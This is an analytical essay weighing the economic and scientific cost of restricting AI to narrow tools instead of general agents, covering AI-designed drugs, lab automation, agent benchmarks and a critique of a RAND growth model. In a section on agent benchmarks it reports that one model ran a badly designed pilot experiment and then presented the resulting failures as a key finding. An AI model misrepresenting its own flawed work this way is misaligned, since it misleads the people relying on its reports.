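By November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies were in human trials, citing a count from the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2026 meeting. Sixty of the drugs had got through Phase 1 and eight through Phase 2.

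Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is the closest to approval of the drugs developed with AI. In its two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the FDA's decision in mid-March 2027. Calling it the first approved AI drug would be rather doubtful, though, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used machine learning together with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the target was already well known. Nimbus's head of research says he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug".

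Other candidates have disappointed. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) describes a drug from Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, for a neurovascular condition. The mid-stage trial found it safe but produced little evidence that it worked.

Clinical trial success rates suggest that AI-discovered drugs are more likely to prove safe than effective. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80% to 90% of molecules from AI-focused companies passed Phase 1, well above the industry's historical average. They infer that AI is good at designing molecules with the general properties a drug needs. In Phase 2, where a drug first has to help patients, the rate drops to about 40%.

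Whether 40% is good depends on which industry average it is compared with. ProMarket, an economics publication, calls 40% the industry's ordinary rate, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* quotes an average of 29% from the data company PitchBook. The choice matters little because PitchBook counted only ten completed trials, of which four succeeded. If AI drugs had a 29% chance of success, ten trials would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. The Phase 1 advantage is more convincing, though it too comes from only about two dozen molecules.

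### More papers on fewer topics

Evidence on science as a whole is harder to interpret, because "AI" covers everything from image classifiers to chatbots. In the largest study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. However, the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5% narrower, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less.

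A threefold difference is far too large to be the effect of the tools alone. Scientists who use AI tend to have more money, more computers and more collaborators, and would publish more anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared AlphaFold users with similar researchers and found a 2.5% increase in papers. That is far smaller than even a 1.5-fold rise in effective research, though papers, like patents, are a poor measure of research output.

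The narrowing of research deserves more attention than the extra papers. AI works best where there is already a lot of data, so scientists who adopt it may crowd into the same well-studied problems. The gain to science would then be smaller than the sum of the gains to individual scientists. AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect because it supplied information about little-studied proteins. Whether a tool broadens or narrows research may therefore depend on whether it creates new information or only analyses existing data.

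In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by one of its doctoral students. The paper had reported large gains from an AI tool in a company's materials laboratory, and economists and journalists had cited it widely. Its figures, and any later estimates that rely on them, cannot be used as evidence.

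### Is medicine short of intelligence?

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argues in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) that missing data, the complexity of biology, regulation and bad incentives hold back cancer treatment far more than a lack of intelligence does. By some estimates, the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed flat for decades. She thinks narrow tools already help with the parts that do need intelligence, such as finding drugs and predicting which ones will be toxic.

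The comparison with medical knowledge is the weakest part of her case. It shows that more publications have not produced more cures, but the reason could equally be a shortage of people with time to read and think about them. The American cancer death rate has also fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke, although she says that all this knowledge has not significantly reduced cancer mortality. Her point about time is much better. If a disease takes five years to progress, researchers need about five years to see whether a drug slows it, unless they find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

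The biologist Ran Blekhman makes a similar case about research in general in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months, breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and recruiting people for a study takes years. If reading papers and thinking of hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. His 5% is an illustrative figure, and it is too low for drug development, where AI can help with a quarter or more of the cost.

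His best example is Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company became this fast by building its own animal facility, getting its experiments approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. People made all of these changes without general agents. This supports Javorsky's advice about where to spend money, but it also means that money and better organisation could shorten some of today's delays even if AI were confined to narrow tools.

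In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus agrees with much of Javorsky's essay but thinks medicine also needs better AI. This fits the view that intelligence and data are complementary inputs. Javorsky's employer campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and her argument suits that campaign, because confining AI loses little benefit if intelligence is not what medicine lacks. But that conclusion holds only if general agents would face the same delays as people, and whether they could shorten trials is a separate question.

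The delays make some of the industry's predictions hard to believe. *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) quotes a recent post by Dario Amodei saying that it will be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. At the current pace of animal tests and trials, a molecule designed at the end of 2026 would reach patients in about 2038. His forecast can therefore come true only if trials become much faster or the cures are already in trials.

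### Could better drugs relieve the trial bottleneck?

Supporters of narrow tools can fairly reply that most of the money in drug development goes on drugs that fail, so a tool that improves the candidates makes trials more productive even if it plays no part in running them. The next table uses the stage costs from Paul and colleagues and changes only the success rates or the cost of discovery.

| Change | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
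|---|---|---|
| None | $873m | |
| Discovery becomes free | $654m | 25% |
| Phase 1 success rises from 54% to 85% | $724m | 17% |
| Phase 1 success rises to 85% and Phase 2 success from 34% to 40% | $657m | 25% |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 68% | $576m | 34% |
| Free discovery, 85% in Phase 1 and 68% in Phase 2 | $432m | 50% |
| Every drug that enters trials succeeds | $278m | 68% |

The scenario in the fourth row roughly matches the record of AI-designed drugs so far, and it would save as much money as making discovery free. Companies would also need fewer trials, because the number of drugs entering Phase 1 for each approval would fall from 8.6 to 4.6. That would leave more hospitals and volunteers available for other candidates. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would be better still, because most drugs fail there, after companies have already spent a lot on them.

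So the reply is right in principle, and calculations that assume unchanged trials understate what narrow tools can do. But there is little evidence that these tools are raising success rates in trials. The Phase 1 improvement is probably real, but the Phase 2 improvement may be due to chance. Companies can also raise their success rate by choosing targets that biologists already understand, as Nimbus did, but the resulting drugs may add less to what existing drugs can do.

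Higher success rates do not make a successful drug arrive sooner, because it still spends about 11.5 years in animal tests, trials and review. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that good predictions will not make trials a formality, as some people expect, because trials also teach researchers about the disease and the drug. AI needs trials too, since better predictions of what works in people require data from people. Regulators would also want a long record of correct predictions before they accepted smaller trials, and only trials can provide one.

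Halving the cost of developing a drug would let companies develop twice as many for the same money. But Bloom and colleagues found that the benefit of each cancer trial has halved about every 12 years. If that continues, even free discovery combined with higher success rates would make up for only about 12 years of the decline.

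## Would general agents remove the limits that narrow tools leave?

A bottleneck adds to the benefit lost by confining AI to narrow tools only if general agents would ease it and narrow tools would not. Human trials, for example, slow down every drug that narrow tools help to find, but they would also slow down drugs found by general agents, unless the agents could run the trials faster.

Suppose a new laboratory has to wait twelve months for a building permit. If ordinary software in the planning office would cut the wait to nine months and agents would cut it to eight, confining AI to narrow tools makes the wait one month longer, not four, because the software would still save the other three. If neither could shorten the wait, confinement doesn't affect it.

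The table groups the main limits by what could ease them. It assumes that each kind of system works well, which is often not yet true.

| Limit | Example | Narrow tool | Digital agent | Agent with robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and management work | Writing a trial protocol, signing up 40 hospitals | Helps with single documents | Could do most of it | Adds nothing |
| Skilled physical work | Dissecting tissue, clearing a jammed machine | Automates standard, repeated steps | Programs machines and instructs people | Could do most of it |
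| Construction and manufacturing | Building a vaccine factory | Improves designs and runs ordinary factory robots | Speeds up planning and purchasing | Adds builders, but not land or materials |
| Legal permission | Approval for a trial or a building | Speeds up paperwork | Speeds up applications and reviews, but cannot grant approval | Adds nothing |
| Time that biology takes | Cells growing, a disease getting worse | Finds early signs of the outcome in some diseases | May find more such signs | Adds nothing |

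Digital agents would help most with office and management work. Physical work and construction also need robots, and ordinary machines already do part of both. Getting permission and waiting on biological processes would still cause some delay, whatever AI a country allowed. But people can change the rules on permission, and a government that wants quicker trials can hire more reviewers without waiting for agents.

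### The case for abundant skilled labour

Optimists about agents argue that skilled labour is scarce at every step from the idea for a treatment to its use in patients. The world has tens of thousands of leading medical researchers. If an AI system could do their work, the computers used to train it could probably run hundreds of millions of copies, more than a thousand for each of those researchers.

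Many of the copies could do work other than research. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days in January 2020, but the American regulator did not authorise it until December, and many poor countries waited much longer for supplies. A hundred million capable remote workers could have found spare factory capacity, planned deliveries, trained new staff and guided people on the production line. Agents might also learn to predict a drug's effects so reliably that regulators would accept smaller trials, or that patients would buy the drug in countries with looser rules. Later, they could design robots to do the physical work.

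Optimists also doubt that a few years of trials matter much compared with the time agents would save. Suppose people working alone would cure a certain cancer in 2200, but agents that arrive in 2035 work out the cure in a year. Even if testing and production then take ten years, patients get the cure in 2046, 154 years earlier.

This works if the cure needs a long period of thinking followed by one set of trials. If researchers have to learn from twenty successive trials, each lasting five years, the trials take a century no matter how fast the agents think. Most diseases probably fall in between, since many trials can run side by side and better analysis could help researchers learn more from each one. The size of the medical loss depends heavily on how many slow steps in a row a cure for cancer would take, which nobody knows.

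The Covid example also shows how much people can do without agents. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials, governments paid for factories before the results came in, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. But this took scientists, doctors and officials away from other work, so nobody could give every disease the same attention. Abundant skilled labour would make the biggest difference for the diseases that don't get that attention.

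General agents would do less to remove the limits that poverty sets. Many people die of diseases that existing medicines could cure, because nobody pays to get the medicine to them. Agents could make delivery cheaper, but someone would still have to decide to pay for it.

### How quickly would organisations use agents?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its main economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and the economy gains only when the products are widely used.

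Institutions set some of these limits. Electric motors reached factories in the late 19th century, but owners gained fairly little until they had rearranged their buildings, retrained their workers and changed how they managed production, which took about forty years. Another limit is that developers discover many of a system's mistakes only when it does real work. Where a mistake could kill someone, they have to start with a few cases and expand slowly. An agent that runs clinical trials would build up its record one trial at a time, over years, whereas one that draws charts can build up a long record in an afternoon.

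If this is right, agents would relieve even the office bottleneck slowly, and a ten-year ban on them would forgo much less benefit than their abilities suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't draw that conclusion. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures, and that such measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

The comparison with electricity fits offices less well than hospitals, because a capable agent could rewrite a company's software and train the staff to use it, while a motor could not redesign the factory around it. Adoption can also be very quick when the work is easy to check. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a basic chart-making task at Epoch AI, where they work. Once Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts, Epoch AI partly automated the task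 in its daily work.

### Can agents do whole jobs yet?

Most of Epoch AI's work is harder to hand over to AI models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees on any task drawn from its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

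A score of 82% does not mean that AI can do 82% of the job. The leaders scored 65% in the previous round, in October, and Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models.

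Results elsewhere range from 3% to 73%, mainly because some tests are much stricter than others:

- OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task.
- Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.
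- The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on a whole freelance project is as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the best agent, Claude Fable 5, at 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test began.
- In The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 fully solved 3% of tasks at over $31 per task, or about $1,000 for each task it solved.

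Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with better models, so the two lowest figures are probably already too low. But even a perfect score on these tests would leave out much of what people do at work. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) explains that he means expert-level work at a computer, which excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. Running a clinical trial is one of the excluded jobs, because a coordinator has to persuade busy hospitals to take part and notice when a patient is about to drop out.

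As long as a person has to check everything an agent produces, the agent saves little more labour than a good tool would. The extra benefit comes task by task, as agents become reliable enough at each one for people to stop checking that work.

### Agents in the laboratory

The need for physical experiments is the limit that most concerns science, and agents have begun to run some of these experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way to make proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed the recipes, software checked that the laboratory could run them, robots mixed and incubated them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The system tested 29,527 recipes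 in six rounds over six months. The best one cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe.

Some of the credit belongs to people, who prepared and loaded the supplies, stopped solid particles from forming in solutions, and improved both the bacterial extract and the DNA that carried the protein's code. Before the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Costs and yields improved sharply in that round, but so many things had changed that it is hard to tell which mattered.

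Each reaction incubated for about 20 hours, so six rounds needed only five days of incubation if all the plates in a round ran together. More robots, better supplies or faster preparation could in principle have shortened the other 25 weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the speed of repeating experiments is the bottleneck in much of life science, and it probably was in this project.

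It is much less clear whether removing that bottleneck takes a general agent. Laboratories commonly use Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing the next experiment based on earlier results, and a bounded program that used it might have found a recipe nearly as good with the same robots. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's head, Jason Kelly, credits running experiments around the clock rather than superior intelligence. GPT-5 did go beyond a standard optimiser by suggesting more than 20 new ingredients, several of which ended up in the best recipes. But chemists could also get such suggestions from a system that only answers questions.

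Kelly also claims that automation shifts a laboratory's costs from 95% overhead to 90% reagents and yields ten times as much data per dollar. These numbers are rough, since the two percentages imply about 18 times as much data per dollar, not ten. Kelly's company also sells the service. But if routine experiments did become several times cheaper, most of that gain would remain under confinement, because the robots and the software that schedules them are narrow.

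General agents should have a larger advantage when something unexpected happens. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots make and test new materials overnight while an AI agent proposes the next experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, puts its pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. But a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop everything until a graduate student wakes up, logs in and checks the cameras.

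Agents can already solve some problems that don't require physical work. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes a laboratory that grows thin crystal films, where the usual software failed to analyse 20 of 203 measurements. An agent successfully analysed 16 of those and left the other four blank because it could not get a reliable value. The agent worked by adjusting a few settings within fixed limits, which a rule could allow without permitting general agents.

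Agents also make it easier to switch a laboratory from one kind of experiment to another. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) wrote a valid laboratory procedure on the first attempt 97% of the time, though only in simulated laboratories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that in a real laboratory, a wrong command can damage equipment or create a safety hazard. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for real robots and instruments, but people designed the experiments, operated the bench and graded the results.

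Google's prototype has a similar division of labour. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026) describes agents that design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot and change the next design in response. A digital copy of the workbench tracks the liquids and the robot's position, so software can catch a collision or an empty container before the robot moves. In one test, the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round improved. Scientists still review the designs and procedures and supervise the robot.

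The false alarm illustrates why faster experiments do not speed up discovery equally. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can follow a correct procedure, get a real measurement and still attach an unsupported explanation to it. The A-Lab had a similar problem in 2023, when a paper in *Nature* reported dozens of new materials. The journal later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. If people have to check every conclusion, their time becomes the next bottleneck.

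In November 2026 the American company Exin Therapeutics said that an agent had treated a live animal. According to WATTBA's *AI-agent kiest gentherapie en voert herseninjectie uit bij levende muis* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 chose a gene therapy and a brain region for a mouse with epilepsy, then gave the injection. Models from OpenAI and xAI each made a different choice. The agents could choose and inject a therapy, but the company now has to wait and measure which one works. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent used to perform controversial brain surgery on a mouse* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to conduct the experiment, so a developer's safeguards can also limit what an agent contributes.

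None of these systems is close to a robot that could do useful work in an unfamiliar laboratory. Each of Ginkgo's carts holds one type of instrument and a robotic arm that loads and unloads standard plates, which travel between carts on a track. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a laboratory may be highly integrated but able to do only a narrow range of physical tasks, or dexterous but hard to connect to an agent. It also describes a test with atomic-force microscopes in which models that answered questions well did not reliably do laboratory work well. Building sites are much less orderly than laboratories, so general-purpose robots may take longer to become useful there.

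Robots are the most uncertain part of general agents' advantage over narrow tools. If robots match a typical person at physical labour around 2030, as forecast on the Bayesian Investor blog, confining AI to narrow tools could forgo large benefits within a few years. If robots develop as slowly as self-driving cars did, agents will depend on people for physical work well into the 2030s, and narrow laboratory machines will keep much of their value.

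### One programme, three timetables

A hypothetical research programme shows how these limits combine. A company wants to develop a protein feed additive that reduces the methane cattle produce. It has to plan and fund the work, run twelve rounds of laboratory experiments, build a pilot factory and test the product on a herd. Each laboratory round takes a month, as in the Ginkgo project.

The assumptions are meant to be generous to agents. Digital agents cut office work to a tenth of its present time, and general-purpose robots cut bench work to a fifth and construction to half. Decisions by funders and regulators take as long as they do now, as do biological processes.

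| Stage | What takes the time, in months | Tools only | Digital agents | Agents and robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and funding | 6 office work, 6 permission | 12 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Laboratory rounds | 4 office work, 7.5 bench work, 0.5 biology | 12 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Pilot factory | 3 office work, 12 construction, 3 permission | 18 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| Feeding trial and review | 3 office work, 12 biology, 3 permission | 18 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
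| Total | | 60 | 45.6 | 33.6 |

Confining AI to narrow tools delays this product, which would take five years, by just over 14 months if the alternative is purely digital agents, and by about 26 months if those agents also have good robots. Even if office work, bench work and construction took no time, the programme would still last 24.5 months.

The 26-month estimate holds only if narrow laboratory machines are no help with the bench work. If they could do it as fast as general-purpose robots, the tools-only programme would take 54 months and the loss would fall to about 20 months.

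The company could also save time by building the factory during the feeding trial, as governments did with Covid vaccines, though it would lose the cost of the factory if the trial failed. The tools-only programme would then take 42 months, less than a programme with digital agents that finishes each stage before starting the next. With agents and robots, the overlapping programme would take about 24 months, so the loss from confinement would shrink to about 18 months.

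Confining AI to narrow tools would also limit how many programmes the country can run at once. Suppose each programme needs 40 skilled people and the country has 4,000 of them, enough for 100 programmes. If agents did nine-tenths of the skilled work, the same people could run 1,000. The shorter timetable gives a one-time gain by making each product available sooner, while the extra programmes would keep producing new products if the country had enough cattle, factory sites and regulators for all the programmes.

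## How large is the loss in a model that compares tools with agents?

Adding up companies' estimates of the months agents would save on products such as a feed additive would not give the loss for a whole country, because agents would also do ordinary work outside research, and some of the extra income would pay for more agents. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, includes all of this in one model of an advanced economy. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them. The agents work safely by assumption, so the difference in GDP between the two worlds is close to the cost of confinement.

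### The two economies

Both worlds start in 2025 with the same population, capital and technology. In Tool World, yearly output is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

K is the stock of buildings and machines, H is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. In Agent World, agents join the workforce:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ω × N))^0.65

N is the number of agents, and ω is how many people's work each agent does. Suppose a country with 100 million workers adds 100 million agents, each as productive as a person. Its workforce doubles, so output rises by 57% at once, and reaches twice its original level when the country has twice as many buildings and machines.

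AI does not appear in the Tool World equation at all. It raises output there only by helping researchers to improve technology, according to an idea production function:

yearly increase in A = λ × R × A^0.45

R is research effort. Sytsma sets the constant λ so that technology initially improves by 0.9% a year. In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers multiplied by 1.1 to 1.9, depending on how good the tools are. In Agent World, R is the number of human researchers plus the number of agents in research, with each agent counted as 1 to 20 people.

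The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the country has:

N = χ × computing hardware

χ is the number of agents that one unit of hardware can run. Each year the country spends part of its GDP on new hardware, which gets 15% cheaper annually. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help to create more agents, so χ rises as hardware gets cheaper. This produces a loop in which agents raise output, some of the output buys hardware, and the hardware runs more agents. The human population, by contrast, grows by only 0.5% to 0.7% a year.

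Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values from wide ranges each time.

| Uncertain quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Research output of a person with AI tools | 1.1 to 1.9 times that of a person without them |
| Ordinary work done by one agent | 1 to 10 people's |
| Research done by one agent | 1 to 20 people's |
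| Share of GDP spent on computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% |
| Computation needed to run one agent | 100 to 100,000 petaFLOP-days |

A petaFLOP-day is the computation done in a day at 10^15 operations per second. Sytsma uses an estimate that the human brain also runs at about this speed, so a year of full-time work takes about 87 petaFLOP-days. The most efficient agents in the simulations therefore need about as much computation as a brain, and the least efficient need about a thousand times more.

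### The average gap and the typical gap

| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, GDP in 2045 is 3.55 times as high with agents as with tools. A few runs in which agents make the economy hundreds or thousands of times larger raise this average well above the gap in a typical simulation. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, GDP after 20 years is about 1.65 times as high with agents. At that ratio, a country limited to tools would forgo about 40% of its potential income in 2045, compared with 72% at a ratio of 3.55.

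In 2% of the simulations, Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World, by about 0.1 percentage points a year. These runs combined little computing hardware with agents that were hardly better than people. The disadvantage may come from the way Sytsma wrote the equations, which give human researchers in Agent World no boost from AI tools. A country that allowed agents would surely keep its tools.

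### Cheap agents matter most

To find out which quantities affect the gap most, Sytsma fitted a random forest, a statistical model, and measured how much worse its predictions got when each input was scrambled. The number of agents per unit of hardware mattered most, but the share of GDP spent on hardware and the agents' research productivity also mattered a great deal. The other quantities, including how much ordinary work an agent can do, had much less effect.

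Recent data suggest that agents may be cheaper than Sytsma assumed. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open models. For comparison, the American labour force is about 170 million people. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, while in Sytsma's equations the cost of running an agent falls by at most 28% a year.

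Spending on hardware is already within the simulated range, near the bottom. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, twice its previous share. The midpoint of Sytsma's range is about 5%, so the average simulation assumes much more investment than is happening now. Today's agents mainly lack the ability to do a whole job, whereas Sytsma assumes that every agent can do at least one person's work from the start.

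### Why using some agents in research gains little

In simulations where agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth is only slightly faster than with tools. Where they make up more than 90%, annual growth in Agent World is more than 30 percentage points higher by 2045. Sytsma's explanation is that new ideas get harder to find, so a modest number of extra researchers barely offsets the growing difficulty, while a huge number can more than offset it.

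Arithmetic also explains part of the jump. If each agent is as productive as one person and the number of human researchers stays the same, research effort rises by a third when agents make up 25% of the workforce. It doubles at 50%, rises tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Going from 50% to 90% therefore adds far more research effort than going from 10% to 50%.

In the simulations with 90% agents in research, agents are also cheap and the country buys a lot of hardware, so there are enormous numbers of agents in offices and factories too. A government therefore can't use the comparison to work out what it would gain by allowing agents to do half of the country's research and nothing else. If allowing this doubled research effort, TFP would be about 10% higher after 20 years, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

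### How much compensation would tools need?

A government that chose tools would give up the extra output in return for benefits that the simulations leave out, such as safety. Sytsma calculates how large those benefits would have to be to make up for the lost output. The calculation adds up each simulation's output from 2025 to 2045, discounting later output by 8% a year. It then finds the percentage increase in Tool World's total that would make a planner indifferent between the two worlds.

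The planner doesn't know which of the 1,000 simulations will come true, so the answer depends on their attitude to risk. Sytsma turns each world's uncertain total into a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed total that the planner would value just as highly:

certainty equivalent = (average of total^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

A higher γ means more aversion to risk. At γ = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean, so a 50-50 gamble between totals of 10 and 40 is worth the same as a guaranteed 20, though its average is 25.

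| Risk aversion, γ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase that Tool World needs | 23% | 21% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| The same increase in years of 2025 GDP | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

A cautious planner needs less compensation because they give most weight to the worst outcomes, and agents add almost nothing in the worst simulations. None of the simulations includes a catastrophe. If some did, a cautious planner would value agents much less.

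An increase of 10% to 23% is much smaller than a 3.55-fold gap in GDP. One reason is that the 3.55 is an average raised by a few extreme runs, and a planner who dislikes risk gives those runs less weight. Another is that in most simulations, Agent World's GDP moves far ahead only after 10 to 15 years. At a discount rate of 8%, a dollar of output in 2045 counts for only 21 cents, and the calculation leaves out all output after that year.

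The next table shows how much the loss depends on these two choices. It gives the total loss in years of 2025 GDP, assuming that output grows by 2.0% a year with tools and 4.6% with agents, the medians from the simulations. The percentages are the increase that Tool World would need.

| Discount rate | Loss through 2045 | Loss through 2065 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.0 years (24%) | 6.9 years (43%) |
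| 3% | 5.5 years (29%) | 22.8 years (67%) |

The top left figure is close to Sytsma's results for planners with little aversion to risk. The same gap in growth rates produces a loss almost eight times as large if the discount rate is 3% and growth lasts another 20 years. A 3% rate is nearer to what many governments use for long-lived public projects.

Sytsma also calculated the required compensation if the gap in growth continues forever after 2045. It rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP. This calculation still uses a discount rate of 8%, and its formula gives a finite value only if growth stays below that rate, so it can't value the simulations with the fastest growth. For a permanent ban, this range is more relevant than 1.2 to 2.8 years, but it is probably still too low.

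### The value of having agents a year earlier

The report also estimates the value of reaching the takeoff, when agents can begin to multiply themselves, one year sooner. It does this by moving the whole economy a year forward from that point, much as Jones and Summers did when they imagined a year without innovation. At a discount rate of 8%, the median value is 60% of 2025 GDP, or about 5% per month, and the middle 90% of simulations range from 20% to 380%. The median is 70% at a discount rate of 5% and 40% at a rate of 12%.

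But the method also counts growth that would have happened without agents. For an economy that grows by a steady 2% a year with tools alone, it gives a value of about 20% of GDP. Subtracting this leaves about 40% as the typical value of having agents a year earlier.

Sytsma infers that safety measures that delay agents by more than about 24 months would cost more than the 1.2 years of GDP in the compensation table. This inference compares the median value of a year's delay with the compensation for the most cautious planner, who would value speed much less. A planner with γ = 1 needs 2.5 years of GDP as compensation. At 40% of GDP per year, a delay would have to last more than six years to lose that much.

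### Where the report contradicts itself

Several figures differ between the text and the tables:

- The main text gives an agent's research productivity as 1 to 10 times a person's, but the table and the appendix give 1 to 20.
- Computing hardware loses 10% of its value each year in the text and 15% in the table.
- The growth advantage when agents do at least 90% of research is 15, 25 or 30 percentage points in different places.
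- The text says that χ could double each time hardware becomes ten times cheaper. With the printed formula, it could rise tenfold.

The formula for Tool World's compensation is also inverted. It divides Tool World's certainty equivalent by Agent World's, which gives a negative number. If the simulations used this formula and the table merely drops the minus sign, the highest figure should be 30% instead of 23%, and the lowest would hardly change.

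The most serious problem is in the research equation. Sytsma says a higher exponent on A makes ideas harder to find, but in the printed equation it makes them easier. The simulations let this exponent change by up to 0.03 as agents take over research, and a change of 0.01 can shift the growth gap by one to three percentage points a year.

The equation doesn't seem to match the results either. If tools raise research effort by half, the middle of Sytsma's range, the equation implies that GDP will be about 8% higher by 2045, but the results table gives 3%. The simulations may therefore have used stronger diminishing returns than the report describes. These contradictions don't change the conclusion that the economy grows faster with agents, but they make it doubtful that a figure such as 3.55 is accurate to two decimal places.

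### Which assumptions make the gap too wide or too narrow?

Sytsma describes Tool World as a world with many narrow systems that help people work, but in the equations tools have no effect on the production of ordinary goods and services. The appendix cites evidence that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% in a range of occupations, but the model applies it only to research. If tools made the average worker 10% more productive, GDP would rise by about 6% at once and 10% after firms had invested in more equipment. That alone would be more than three times the whole benefit of tools in the simulations. Omitting this effect therefore widens the gap between tools and agents for a plan such as Aguirre's, which permits coding assistants and self-driving cars, but the omission is reasonable for a rule that allows AI only in science.

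The gap is also wider because research tools in the model, however good, can't quite double a person's output. That limit would be generous for a tool like AlphaFold, whose users published 2.5% more papers, but it rules out much better tools over the next 20 years.

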